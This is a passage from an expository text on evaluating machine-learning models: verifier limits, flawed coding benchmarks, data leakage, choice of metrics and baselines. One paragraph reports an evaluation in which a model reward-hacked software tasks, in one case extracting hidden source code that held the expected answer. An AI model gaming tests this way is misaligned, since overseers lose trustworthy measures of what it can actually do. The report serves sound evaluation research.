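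Splitting limits the scale of verification. Each neuron can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 neurons could in principle need $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$. In practice the bounds settle most neurons without a split, particularly when the input region is small. The limit therefore depends on the region as well as the network's size, and a large network over a tiny region can be easier to verify than a small one over a wide region. Researchers track the field's progress with an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks.

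With camera images, the harder part is writing the property to be proved. Nobody can define the set of all photographs that contain a pedestrian as a list of limits on pixel values. Engineers can prove that the answer for one photograph stays the same when every pixel changes slightly, but that proof does not cover other photographs.

The verifier may also be wrong. The 2024 competition report lists 403 results from one tool, Marabou, as incorrect or lacking a counterexample. If a tool claims to have found an input that breaks the property, anyone can check the claim by running that input through the network. A false claim of proof is much harder to detect, and the organisers suggested checking such claims more rigorously.

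A property of single answers also doesn't show what happens when the aircraft follows a series of them. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) checked the network together with the aircraft's motion and found the combination unsafe.

### Code that passes its tests

For code written by a language model, the usual reference is a set of tests, but a program can pass them and still be wrong. Of the 48 programs that passed the entry tests in Ron and colleagues' experiment, 21 failed later. This is unsurprising, since 200 random tests have a 92% chance of missing a mistake that affects 419 inputs in a million. A metamorphic test aimed at the geometry would have done better. Moving the middle point of a long, flat triangle closer to the long side doesn't change the smallest circle that contains all three points, but the faulty programs calculate a larger circle.

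SWE-bench Verified takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a problem description and the project's code, and writes a change to the code, called a patch. The benchmark counts the patch as right if it passes tests that the model has not seen, including tests that developers wrote for their own fix. Those tests can be too strict or too weak.

OpenAI's audit mainly found tests that were too strict. In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details that a correct patch could lack. One test requires a function named `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions, so a patch that solves the problem under another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features missing from the description. The auditors had picked problems that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. The 59.4% figure therefore doesn't apply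 to the rest of the set, and the audit was poorly suited to finding tests that are too easy.

OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. Its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning included information from published release notes about a parameter that the tests required but the description did not. Like the model that overlooks half-hidden pedestrians, it scored higher because it had learned the quirks of the reference. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, now labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

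OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks, and software engineers found 249 in a separate review. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, against 4.1% for the agents. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must be passing at least a third of the broken ones.

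Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) also looked for wrong patches that pass. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, they studied three coding tools on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed for their own fix, so they also ran the rest. They then had a language model write tests to find differences in behaviour between each patch and the developers' fix. Of the patches that had passed, 29.6% behaved differently from the fix, though a different solution can still be right. They inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% of those 77 to be certainly wrong.

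*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) went further by having a language model write plausible but wrong patches, and then tests that reject them. These stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, and lowered the best agent's score from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one case, 25 patches failed because they could not handle a password that was a number instead of text. METR instead had its four maintainers review 296 patches from AI models.

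| What counts as a failure | Share of passing patches that fail | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Failing the project's full set of tests | 7.8% | Wang and colleagues |
| Being wrong, estimated from tests and inspection | 11% | Wang and colleagues |
| Failing stronger tests written by a language model | 19.8% | Yu and colleagues |
| Not being acceptable to a maintainer, allowing for disagreement | about half | METR |

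These studies used different tools and models, so their figures are not increasingly accurate measurements of the same thing. The 19.8% may include some correct patches, because language models wrote the tests and helped decide which alternative solutions were equivalent. METR's figure includes patches that work but are badly written, and the models had no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments, as a human programmer would. An estimate of 11% to 20% seems more reasonable than half for the share of patches that are actually wrong.

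Sometimes the score depends mostly on how evaluators treat cheating. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A time horizon of one hour means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested this way, in one task by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon is 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40) if METR counts cheating attempts as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. If METR excludes them, the estimate is 71 hours, but the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the longest tasks then have no data.

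METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions. All three figures come from the same attempts by the same model, and they differ by a factor of at least 24 because of one decision about what counts as a right answer. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underrate the model, which might have solved the task without cheating. But an engineer who needs working code should still count it as a failure, because an attempt that only finds the expected answer doesn't produce a working program.

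## Dividing the data so that the test resembles use

A test can mislead even when all its reference answers are correct. If the test cases were in the model's training data, as happened with SWE-bench Verified, a high score may only show that the model memorised them. Training data that closely resembles the test cases can mislead nearly as much. Suppose an engineer records ten seconds of vibration from each of 20 bearings, cuts the recordings into one-second pieces, shuffles all 200 and sets 40 aside for testing. A typical test piece then has about seven pieces of the same recording in the training set. The model can score well by recognising individual bearings, but the engineer needs to know how well it will work on bearings that have not been installed yet.

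Whatever will be new to the model in use must also be new to it in the test. Engineers arrange this with a grouped split, which puts all examples that share something, such as a bearing or a factory, in either the training data or the test data.

| What will be new in use | What engineers hold out for the test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Another unit of the same kind | Whole physical units | Every recording from some of the bearings |
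| Another place or maker | Whole sites, machines or manufacturers | All data from one factory |
| Later cases | Everything after a certain date | Training on data up to 2016, testing on data from 2018 |
| A new design | Whole design families | Every pump with one type of impeller |
| Values beyond those tried so far | One end of a variable's range | All runs at the heaviest loads |

### Choosing the split

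How to divide the data depends on what the engineer wants to claim. *Early-Cycle Internal Impedance Enables ML-Based Battery Cycle Life Predictions Across Manufacturers* (2024) used data on battery cells tested in sets of three, each set under identical conditions. Supporting a claim about other cells requires holding out a whole set, because holding out one cell would leave the other two from its set in the training data. The study held out every cell tested at one combination of temperature and voltage range to support a claim about new operating conditions, and every cell from one manufacturer to support a claim about new cell types.

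A split can be too strict for the model's intended use. A battery monitor that follows the same cells for years can learn from their early life, so the fair test is to train on early charging cycles and predict later ones in the same cells. *BatteryLake* (2026), a benchmark for battery ageing, requires the split in every experiment to be specified as random, by time or by cell.

A model in use will often face several new conditions at once. *Joint Remaining Useful Life Prediction and Capacity Estimation of Lithium-Ion Batteries* (2026) trained on 41 cells from two batches dated 2017 and tested on 40 cells from a 2018 batch with different charging protocols. For materials, *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning* (2026) tests new structural groups and property values outside the familiar range separately, then together. The separate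 tests help an engineer see which of the two the model can't handle.

Sometimes nobody has recorded which unit produced which data. Factories usually file vibration data by sensor rather than by bearing, so Vieira and colleagues suggest holding out whole sensors. But a sensor also picks up vibration from neighbouring bearings, so they consider it safer to hold out groups of nearby sensors or entire machines.

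A test category chosen to be new may still resemble the training data. *MOOD* (2026) found that highly symmetrical crystals, which benchmarks hold out as unfamiliar, lie near the centre of the training data. In several cases they were closer to its average than a random sample of ordinary materials. Strict grouping can also waste data. *Benchmarking bandgap prediction in semiconductors under experimental and realistic evaluation settings* (2026) dropped 451 of its 1,705 materials because they didn't fit exactly one category.

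### How leakage happens

Data leakage is any flaw in collecting, processing or dividing data that lets a model score well in ways that will not be available in use. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured several forms of it on 2,047 data sets by running each analysis twice, once correctly and once with a single flaw, and comparing the AUROCs. The main forms are these:

- Preprocessing on all the data. The engineer scales the inputs using averages that include the test set. Textbooks give this the most attention, but Roth found that it raised the AUROC by less than half a percentage point. Preprocessing that uses the answers is worse. Replacing each supplier's name with that supplier's share of faulty parts, test parts included, is an example of a method that added about 2 points.
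- Overlapping or neighbouring segments. Two windows cut from one signal may share readings, or nearly repeat each other without sharing any. In the power-grid data of *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026), 45.8% of the test rows had a near-copy in training, almost always from a few rows away in the same file. Holding out whole files cost the same type of model 0.31 on a score that runs from 0 to 1.
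- Duplicates. The more easily a model memorises single examples, the more it gains from copies of test rows in its training data. At a duplication rate of 30%, Roth found that an unrestricted decision tree gained 6.4 points more than logistic regression, a much less flexible method. Duplicates can therefore change which model looks best.
- Future information. A random split lets the model train on records made after the ones it must predict. On 14 data sets with genuine dates, this was worth 2.3 points on average. An input can have the same defect, for example a repair code that a mechanic enters only after the failure.
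- Repeated use of the test set. When Roth picked the best of ten configurations by its test score, the AUROC was 4 points higher than for a configuration picked at random. Some of that gain is probably real, because the ten differed in quality. It was still 3.9 points on data sets of 10,000 rows, where luck counts for little.

Roth treated the rows of nearly all these data sets as independent and left open how far the results apply to grouped data, such as vibration recordings, where leakage can inflate the score by far more than 4 points.

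### One model, several test sets

Scores usually fall when engineers replace a random split with a grouped one. Maher and Yerken (2025), in *Comprehensive Machine Learning for Lithium-Ion Battery State-of-Health Estimation*, report a typical error of 0.08 with random splits and about 3 when all data from a cell stay together. But a grouped split also removes some cells from training altogether, and the reduced variety in the training data could by itself make the model worse.

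Vieira and colleagues separated the two explanations by training a model once and changing only the test set, so any difference between its scores must come from the test recordings. They used a small neural network and three public collections of bearing vibrations, from Case Western Reserve University, Paderborn University and the University of Ottawa. The AUROCs below are for raw vibration signals, averaged over the types of fault.

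| Test recordings | Case Western | Paderborn | Ottawa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearings not used in training | 63.2% | 54.3% | 87.3% |
| Known bearings under a new operating condition | 100% | 86.9% | not tested |
| Repeated recordings of known bearings under known conditions | not tested | 98.6% | not tested |
| Some known bearings, with a more severe fault | not tested | not tested | 90.2% |
| The last part of the training recordings | 100% | 98.6% | 99.9% |

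On the Case Western data, each model trained on three recordings: one of a bearing with a damaged inner ring, one with a damaged outer ring and one with a damaged ball. It then identified the faults of those three bearings perfectly at motor loads absent from its training data. A model can't learn what all faults of one type have in common from a single example, so it had most likely learned to tell three particular bearings apart. Vieira and colleagues examined one of the networks and found that the features it relied on most were similar across recordings of the same bearing but inconsistent in other bearings with the same fault.

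The drop to 63.2% has a second possible cause, because every unseen Case Western bearing also had a fault of a different size. The Paderborn experiment is more convincing because its faults developed during accelerated wear tests, so they vary from bearing to bearing much as they would in a factory. The network trained on three of the four operating conditions and on 15 of the 20 repeated recordings made under each. On unseen bearings, it did little better than guessing. It scored 32.6 points higher on known bearings under a new operating condition, even though many researchers regard a new condition as a demanding test.

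The gain from known bearings was much smaller on the Ottawa data, at 3 to 6 points depending on the form of the input. Only a minority of the test recordings came from known bearings, which limited the effect. The Ottawa researchers also recorded every bearing both before and after it was damaged, so recognising a bearing doesn't reveal whether it is faulty. The error from leakage therefore depends on how well a unit's identity predicts the right answer.

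Leakage also distorts decisions made during development. Vieira and colleagues tried the Paderborn network with three forms of input: the raw signal, its frequency spectrum, and its envelope spectrum, which brings out the regular knocking of a damaged part. On unseen bearings, the envelope spectrum was clearly best, scoring 77.0% against 61.3% for the frequency spectrum. On known bearings under a new condition, the frequency spectrum did better, scoring 92.3% against 87.8%. An engineer who relied on the second test would choose the worse input for new bearings.

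### Scoring higher than is possible

With real data, nobody knows the best score a model could legitimately reach, so Vieira and colleagues created a data set for which they could calculate it. It has 48 bearings, half of them faulty. Each sample has three features that indicate a fault. These average 1.5 in faulty bearings and 0 in healthy ones, with random noise of standard deviation 1. Each sample also has 48 identity features, one per bearing, and the feature for its own bearing averages 8.

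The best rule for an unseen bearing is to average the three fault features and report a fault if the result exceeds 0.75, halfway between 0 and 1.5. Averaging three values reduces the noise to $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$, so the threshold lies about 1.3 standard deviations from either group's mean. The accuracy is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{1.5\sqrt{3}}{2}\right) \approx 0.903$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. No model can expect to beat 90.3% on new bearings.

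When the test samples came from the same bearings as the training samples, logistic regression scored higher than a decision tree limited to three yes-or-no questions in a row. Logistic regression adds up the features with a weight for each, so it can memorise every training bearing by giving the identity features of faulty bearings positive weights and those of healthy bearings negative ones. The tree has too few questions to do this for many bearings, so as their number grows it has to rely on the fault features. On unseen bearings both models scored lower, and the tree was the better model whenever there were at least four bearings in training, so the test on the training bearings had ranked the two models wrongly.

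The example has cleaner identity features than real bearings do, but it may help explain why large neural networks look so strong in this field. Vieira and colleagues properly separated the bearings between training and test data and found that a random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 85.1% on the Case Western data, while the neural network reached at most 74.5%.

### How common the problem is

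Vieira and colleagues examined how 18 papers from 2025 on bearing faults divided their data. They drew ten at random from one leading journal and added eight from elsewhere. Eight of the 18 used random splits, nine split by operating condition, and one didn't explain its split. None reported a split by bearing. Sixteen reported results of 98% or higher, and five of those reported 100%.

Eighteen papers are a small sample, and the last eight were not chosen at random. But earlier reviews found similar results. One found flawed designs in 40 of 41 studies of the Case Western data, and another found rigorous splits in only six of 55 papers.

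A few studies do report excellent results on unseen bearings. The researchers who published the Paderborn data reported 98.3% accuracy with separate bearings for training and testing, but Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce it despite clear instructions. Nobody has explained the discrepancy, so a better method may exist, and the 54.3% may reflect the limits of this particular network more than the difficulty of the task.

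### The price of a strict split

Holding out whole units leaves fewer for training, and extra recordings of the same units are a poor substitute for more units. Vieira and colleagues varied the number of Ottawa bearings in training from one to four per fault type, while keeping the total number of samples the network processed about the same. The network's AUROC on unseen bearings rose with every bearing added. They saw the same trend in the other collections.

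But each bearing added to the training set leaves one fewer for testing. With four of the five bearings per fault type in training, the score for each fault depends on a single bearing, which may be unusually easy or hard. On the Paderborn data, where each test set had two bearings per class, the 55% average for raw signals was taken over 100 splits. The scores had a standard deviation of nearly 20 points, so a researcher who tried only one split could easily have reported 35% or 75%.

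Engineers can reduce this noise by repeating the split many times and reporting the average and the spread. Grouped cross-validation does this systematically by using each group of units as the test set in turn. Repetition removes the effect of chance in any one split, but only testing more bearings can show how much bearings in general differ. Before release, engineers can retrain the chosen model on all the units. The grouped test will then probably slightly underestimate the model's performance, which is safer than overestimating it.

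A random split avoids these problems, but it measures how well the model performs on units already seen in training rather than on new ones. If there are too few units for a stable grouped test, an honest report gives a wide range of possible scores.

### Solar cells and a lookup table

Han and Zhou (2026), in *Provenance-grouped protocol for evaluating machine learning in perovskite photovoltaics*, found a similar problem in research on a new type of solar cell. Researchers train models on a public archive of published results to predict a cell's efficiency, the percentage of incoming light it turns into electricity, from its materials and manufacturing steps. Of the 23,620 cells that Han and Zhou kept from the archive, 62.3% had the same recorded recipe as at least one other cell, usually from the same publication.

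To show how much this matters, they built a lookup table that learns nothing. It predicts the median efficiency of the training cells with the same recipe, or of all training cells if none match. Under the random split used for the best published model, the table's average error was 2.934 percentage points of efficiency, and the published model's was 2.936.

They then tested 13 models under increasingly strict splits. The lowest error was 1.97 points with a random split, 2.40 with identical recipes kept together, 2.83 on new publications, 2.91 on new institutions and 3.19 on later years. Always guessing the training median gave an error of about 3.7 points on both the random split and new institutions. The best model's error was 48% lower than this on the random split, but only 22% lower on cells from new institutions.

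Han and Zhou measured leakage separately from training variety by keeping the test cells and the training set size fixed while changing which cells were in training. Including other cells from the same publications as the test cells lowered the error by 0.22 points, or by 0.60 if identical recipes were also allowed. Including cells from the same institution lowered it by 0.11. The model never received the name of the publication or institution, but the names of materials and layers can indicate which laboratory made a cell.

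The ranking of the seven models also changed. Rankings from two random splits had a median correlation of 0.86, but the correlation between a random split and a split by institution was −0.25, so the random split did not show which model would do best at new institutions. Han and Zhou also argue that neural networks do better than tree-based models at new institutions, but the networks' lead was only 0.02 points, with an uncertainty of 0.06. The evidence is much stronger for later years, when cells had become more efficient. Tree-based models average the outcomes in their training data, and none predicted an efficiency above 19.4%, while neural networks predicted up to 21.8%. A split by time can therefore also test predictions outside the range used in training.

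### Signs of leakage

A reviewer who has only a report, or a report and the data, can look for several signs:

- The report doesn't state which examples the researchers kept together, or it describes a split by operating condition as if the units were new.
- Scores are close to perfect although the model trained on very few units, or every model and every form of input does almost equally well.
- A lookup table or a nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the answers of the most similar training cases, comes close to the model's score.
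- The score is much lower on test cases that have no close match in training. In *Refnd* (2026), a neural network's predictions for peptides (short chains of amino acids) had a correlation of 0.73 with the measurements where a training peptide was at least 80% identical, and 0.50 where the closest was at most 50% identical. Unusual cases may simply be harder, so this sign calls for a grouped test and doesn't settle the matter.
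- All examples of one class come from the same unit. The Case Western collection has only one pair of healthy bearings, and two earlier studies that separated the faulty bearings still had the healthy pair in both training and test data.
- The unit or site is easy to predict from the inputs, which *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) lists as a warning sign. It does no harm if the split already keeps units apart.
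- Nobody has counted the overlap. The makers of *MagBridge-Battery* (2026) publish a leaky split for comparison with their recommended one, and report that 59 cells appear in more than one part of it. The recommended split has none.
- The test score rises from version to version while results on fresh data stay the same. The researchers have then probably been tuning the model to the test set, and they need a new one.

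## What accuracy and other scores leave out

A good split ensures that a score measures performance on new cases, but the engineer still has to choose which score to use. Accuracy is often a poor choice because it treats a missed fault and a false alarm as equally bad.

### Accuracy depends on how common faults are

Let $p$ be the prevalence, the share of cases in which the fault is really present. The model gets these cases right at its true-positive rate (TPR), the share of real faults that it reports. The remaining $1-p$ are sound, and the model gets them right at its true-negative rate (TNR), the share of sound cases that it passes. Adding the two gives

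$$\text{accuracy} = (1-p)\,\text{TNR} + p\,\text{TPR}$$

Suppose a factory makes 10,000 welds, 100 of them defective, so $p$ is 0.01. Model A classifies every weld as sound, so it detects no defects, but its accuracy is $0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 0$, or 99%. Model B detects 95% of the defective welds and passes 96% of the sound ones, so its accuracy is $0.99 \times 0.96 + 0.01 \times 0.95$, or 96.0%. Model B has the lower accuracy, but it detects 95 defective welds, with 396 false alarms.

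If a missed defect costs \$50,000 and a re-inspection \$200, A's missed defects cost \$5,000,000. B's five missed defects cost \$250,000 and re-inspecting the 491 welds it flags costs \$98,200, for a total of \$348,200. A is more accurate but costs about 14 times as much. The accuracy ranking also depends on the share of defective welds in the batch, and B would be more accurate if that share were above about 4%.

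Research data often have the opposite imbalance. Vieira and colleagues point out that collections of bearing recordings contain a disproportionate number of faults. In the Ottawa collection, 40 of the 60 recordings come from faulty bearings, so a model that always reports a fault would be right 67% of the time, compared with 1% in a factory where 1% of recordings show a fault.

Other common scores separate the two kinds of error or weight them differently. Recall is the true-positive rate, precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and balanced accuracy is the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates.

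| Score | Model A | Model B | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 96.0% | Whether the errors are missed defects or false alarms |
| Recall | 0% | 95.0% | False alarms: flagging every weld gives 100% |
| Precision | undefined | 19.3% | Missed defects: flagging one obviously cracked weld gives 100% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50.0% | 95.5% | Prevalence and costs |

Precision also changes with prevalence. On a test set with equal numbers of sound and defective welds, 96% of B's alarms would be real. In the factory, where defects are rarer, only one in five is real, and inspectors may stop taking the alarms seriously.

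Balanced accuracy doesn't change with prevalence, but it gives a percentage point of missed defects the same weight as a percentage point of false alarms. A model that finds 99% of defects and passes 92% of sound welds has a balanced accuracy of 95.5%, the same as B, and costs \$228,200. A model that finds 92% of defects and passes 99% of sound welds also has a balanced accuracy of 95.5%, but costs \$438,200.

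### Choosing a threshold from costs

Most models give each case a numerical score, and the engineer chooses the score above which the model raises an alarm. Lowering this threshold finds more defects but causes more false alarms. In the weld example, one more percentage point of detection means one more defect found, which saves \$49,800 after paying for its re-inspection. One more percentage point of false alarms means 99 more re-inspections, which cost \$19,800. Lowering the threshold therefore saves money as long as each extra point of detection adds less than about 2.5 points of false alarms.

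If the score is a trustworthy probability $q$ that the weld is defective, and re-inspection always finds the defect, then passing the weld has an expected cost of $50{,}000\,q$ dollars and re-inspecting it costs 200 dollars. Re-inspection is therefore cheaper whenever $q$ exceeds $200/50{,}000$, or 0.4%. A threshold of 50%, the default in much software, would be right only if a re-inspection cost half as much as a missed defect.

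Where a missed fault could kill someone, the engineer instead works out the highest acceptable miss rate from the tolerable error rate, then chooses the threshold that meets it with the fewest false alarms. Either way, engineers should choose the threshold using validation data, not the test set.

### What the AUROC averages away

The AUROC sums up a model's performance over all thresholds and doesn't depend on prevalence. This makes it convenient for comparing models during development, but two models with the same AUROC can suit different jobs.

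Suppose detector C ranks 80% of the defective welds above every sound one and places the other defective welds at random among the sound ones. Detector D ranks every defective weld above 80% of the sound ones, but places the defective welds at random among the other 20%. Both have an AUROC of 90%. At the costs above, C's best threshold misses 20 defects and costs \$1,016,000, while D can find every defect for \$416,000. If a missed defect cost only \$5,000, C would be the better choice, at \$116,000 against \$416,000.

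Forecasters face the same choice. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports the economic value of two models' warnings of extreme temperature and wind. The physics-based model caught more of the extremes, so its warnings were worth more where protection is cheap compared with the losses. The learned model gave fewer false warnings, which made its warnings worth more where protection is expensive.

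An AUROC averaged over several kinds of fault can also hide a weak detector. On the Ottawa data, Vieira and colleagues' best network had an average AUROC of 93.1% on unseen bearings. They then set the threshold for each kind of fault so that the network found 90% of the faults, and measured the false alarms.

| Fault | False-alarm rate at 90% detection |
|---|---|
| Inner ring | 6.5% |
| Outer ring | 7.6% |
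| Ball | 9.1% |
| Cage (the part that keeps the balls apart) | 46.3% |

The cage detector's AUROC was 80.8%, and the other three were all above 96.7%. A machine that stops on any of the four alarms would have a higher false alarm rate than the worst detector alone. If the detectors' false alarm rates hold for fully healthy bearings and their errors are independent, 58% of healthy one-second recordings would set off at least one alarm. The estimate for cage faults is rough, because it varied widely between splits and each test set came from only 24 recordings.

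On the Case Western data, the random forest had an average AUROC of 85.1%, with false-alarm rates of 27% to 42% at 90% detection. On the Paderborn data, its average AUROC was 79.6%, and its false-alarm rates at the same detection rate were 24% for inner-ring faults and 60% for outer-ring faults. Few factories could work with such a detector, even though an AUROC in the eighties may sound good. A report should therefore give the false-alarm rate for each fault at the detection rate the application needs.

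Researchers who want a single number have tried alternatives to the full AUROC. *Benchmark of Data Preprocessing Methods for Imbalanced Classification* (2023) argues that when faults are very rare, even a false-alarm rate of 10% may be too high in practice, so much of the AUROC comes from thresholds that nobody would use. It therefore calculates the area over only the lower false-alarm rates. Many others prefer the area under the precision-recall curve. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the common claim that this area is generally better for rare faults, and show that it can give too much weight to improvements in groups where positive cases are more common.

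### Small average errors and large errors at the peak

When a model predicts a quantity, common cases dominate the average error. Suppose an engineer checks a learned model's predictions of the stress in a crane hook on 1,000 lifts. The predictions are 2 megapascals too high on 960 ordinary lifts and 45 megapascals too low on 40 lifts near the maximum load.

| Measure | Result (megapascals) |
|---|---|
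| Mean signed error | +0.1 |
| Mean absolute error | 3.7 |
| Root-mean-square error | 9.2 |
| 95th percentile of absolute error | 2 |
| 99th percentile of absolute error | 45 |
| Maximum absolute error | 45 |
| Mean signed error near maximum load | −45 |

If the true peak stress in the hook is 300 megapascals and the steel yields at 280, the model's prediction of 255 makes the hook look safe. The root-mean-square error, which squares the errors before averaging them, may suggest a problem but doesn't show where it is. Even the 95th percentile of the error misses it, because heavy lifts are only 4% of the total. The share of tests above the chosen percentile has to be smaller than the share of cases that matter. The maximum error catches the problem, but it tends to grow with the number of tests, and a single faulty measurement can determine it. The signed error for each range of loads is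 the most useful figure here, because it shows where the model fails and in which direction.

Learned weather models are a recent and disputed example. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared models trained on weather from 1979 to 2017 with HRES, a physics-based model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Over all days in 2020, most of the learned models had a lower root-mean-square error than HRES. The researchers then looked only at the places and times where the weather broke a local record for the month, including 162,751 heat records on land. HRES did better on heat, cold and wind records at almost every forecast range.

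The learned models had little bias over the whole year, but they predicted temperatures that were too low during record heat and too high during record cold. The error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. The models also predicted fewer records than occurred.

Choosing test cases by their outcome can favor a biased model, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. A model that added five degrees to every forecast would look better on record-hot days but be worse on nearly all others. Zhang and colleagues therefore also selected cases in which the forecast itself exceeded the old record, and HRES still did better.

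In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) object that the comparison with HRES is between different kinds of forecast. A model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the mean of the possible outcomes. If 30 and 40 degrees are equally likely, it predicts 35, and so can't predict the extreme. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, which can reach 40 degrees whether or not the real weather does.

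Wessel and colleagues instead compared ensembles, sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. In 2022, between 39% and 45% of record temperatures were higher than every forecast in the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made. For WeatherNext 2, a learned ensemble, the figure was 9% to 17%. The result depended on the reference data. Two standard estimates of the year's temperatures contained 622,799 and 795,818 record temperatures, and only 317,268 appeared in both. The learned models' advantage was inconsistent against the first estimate, but they did better again against measurements from 5,778 weather stations.

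The two findings are compatible. An engineer who treats a prediction of the mean as a prediction of the peak will underestimate the peak. A model that predicts a whole distribution, or a high quantile, can avoid this error, though Wessel and colleagues tested only heat in a single year. Messori and colleagues conclude from 73 peer-reviewed studies that physics-based models still do better on record-breaking events. They recommend reporting results by how rare the event is and comparing the whole distribution of forecasts with that of observations.

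### When a stated probability can be trusted

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the event happens. Among the welds it gives a 20% chance of a defect, about 20% should be defective. Engineers check this with a reliability table, which groups cases by stated probability. Here is one for another invented model and the same 10,000 welds.

| Stated probability | Welds | Defects expected | Defects found | Observed frequency |
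|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,000 | 9 | 54 | 0.6% |
| 2% | 800 | 16 | 12 | 1.5% |
| 20% | 150 | 30 | 12 | 8% |
| 80% | 50 | 40 | 22 | 44% |
| All | 10,000 | 95 | 100 | 1% |

The total is nearly right, but the model is overconfident at both ends. It gives the 9,000 welds in the first row a defect probability of 0.1%. This is below the 0.4% threshold, so the engineer passes them, and the missed defects cost \$2,700,000. Re-inspecting them all would have cost \$1,800,000. The AUROC doesn't measure this error because it depends only on the order of the scores, which is good here.

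The engineer can correct the model by replacing each stated probability with the frequency observed on separate validation data. If the frequencies are the same there, the model becomes calibrated, but every group's probability is now above 0.4%. The cheapest policy is then to re-inspect every weld, so the model no longer affects the decision. If a re-inspection cost \$500, the threshold would rise to 1%, and the model would become useful because the engineer could save money by skipping the first group.

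If 1% of welds have a defect, a model that gives every weld a 1% chance of one is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one weld from another. Forecasters therefore look for predictions that are as sharp, or informative, as possible while remaining calibrated. The Brier score rewards both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a defect and 0 for none, so lower is better. Always stating 1% scores 0.00990. The model in the table scores only slightly better, at 0.00977, and its corrected version scores 0.00889.

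A forecast can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for rare events. Wessel and colleagues applied a standard statistical correction to the physics-based ensemble and found its temperature forecasts well calibrated in general, but record heat occurred 0.72 times as often as the corrected forecasts implied. The ratio was 1.48 for the uncorrected ensemble and about 0.97 for WeatherNext 2. A reliability table can show such differences only if its extreme rows contain enough cases, and those rows usually contain the fewest.

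### Compared with what?

A score means little without the score of a method that needs no learning for comparison. For the welds, two trivial rules are to pass every weld, which costs \$5,000,000, and to re-inspect every weld, which costs \$2,000,000, so a model is worth using only if it costs less than \$2,000,000. For a quantity that changes slowly, such as the temperature of a large tank, the trivial rule is to predict the last measured value.

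The model should then be compared with a properly adjusted version of the best existing method. In Wessel and colleagues' test, WeatherNext 2's error score for forecasts three days ahead was 25% lower than that of the physics-based ensemble. But statistically correcting the ensemble lowered its score by 14%, and many weather services already apply such corrections. Compared with the corrected ensemble, WeatherNext 2's score was about 13% lower, which is still a substantial advantage but only about half as large.

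Research on fluid flow shows how far a weak comparison can mislead a field. Conventional programs solve the equations of flow numerically, and many researchers have trained models to do it faster. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed 76 articles that claimed to outperform a standard method on such equations. They judged that 60 of them (79%) had used a weak baseline. They set two conditions for a fair comparison:

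- The two methods must have equal accuracy or equal running time. A conventional solver can give up accuracy for speed, so comparing a rough learned solver with a very precise conventional one could "show" that a method is faster than itself.
- The conventional method must be an efficient one for that problem.

McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the conventional method beat the learned one in seven. They mostly chose highly cited articles on simple flows, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field. They also found that articles with fair comparisons tended to report smaller improvements.

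Later work has made the comparisons fairer, and the results are mixed. *FD-Bench* (2025) provides a common benchmark for learned fluid simulation. *Numerical PDE solvers outperform neural PDE solvers* (2025) found that a widely used learned solver, the Fourier neural operator, generalises less well than a conventional one. *Generative AI in Turbulence* (2026) warns against uncritically comparing a model trained for one narrow problem with general-purpose software, which has to be robust on many problems.

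Huang and Stuart (2026), in *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, matched learned solvers with suitable conventional ones on three problems, including the air pressure on a vehicle's surface. At low to moderate accuracy, the learned solvers could be much faster on all three. At high accuracy, the conventional solvers won on all three. Huang and Stuart deliberately ignored the cost of producing training data and fitting the model. If that cost is $C_0$, and one answer costs $C_s$ from the conventional solver and $C_m$ from the model, the model saves money only after

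$$N = \frac{C_0}{C_s - C_m}$$

answers. If the conventional solver also produced the training data, $N$ is larger than the number of training examples, however fast the model is.

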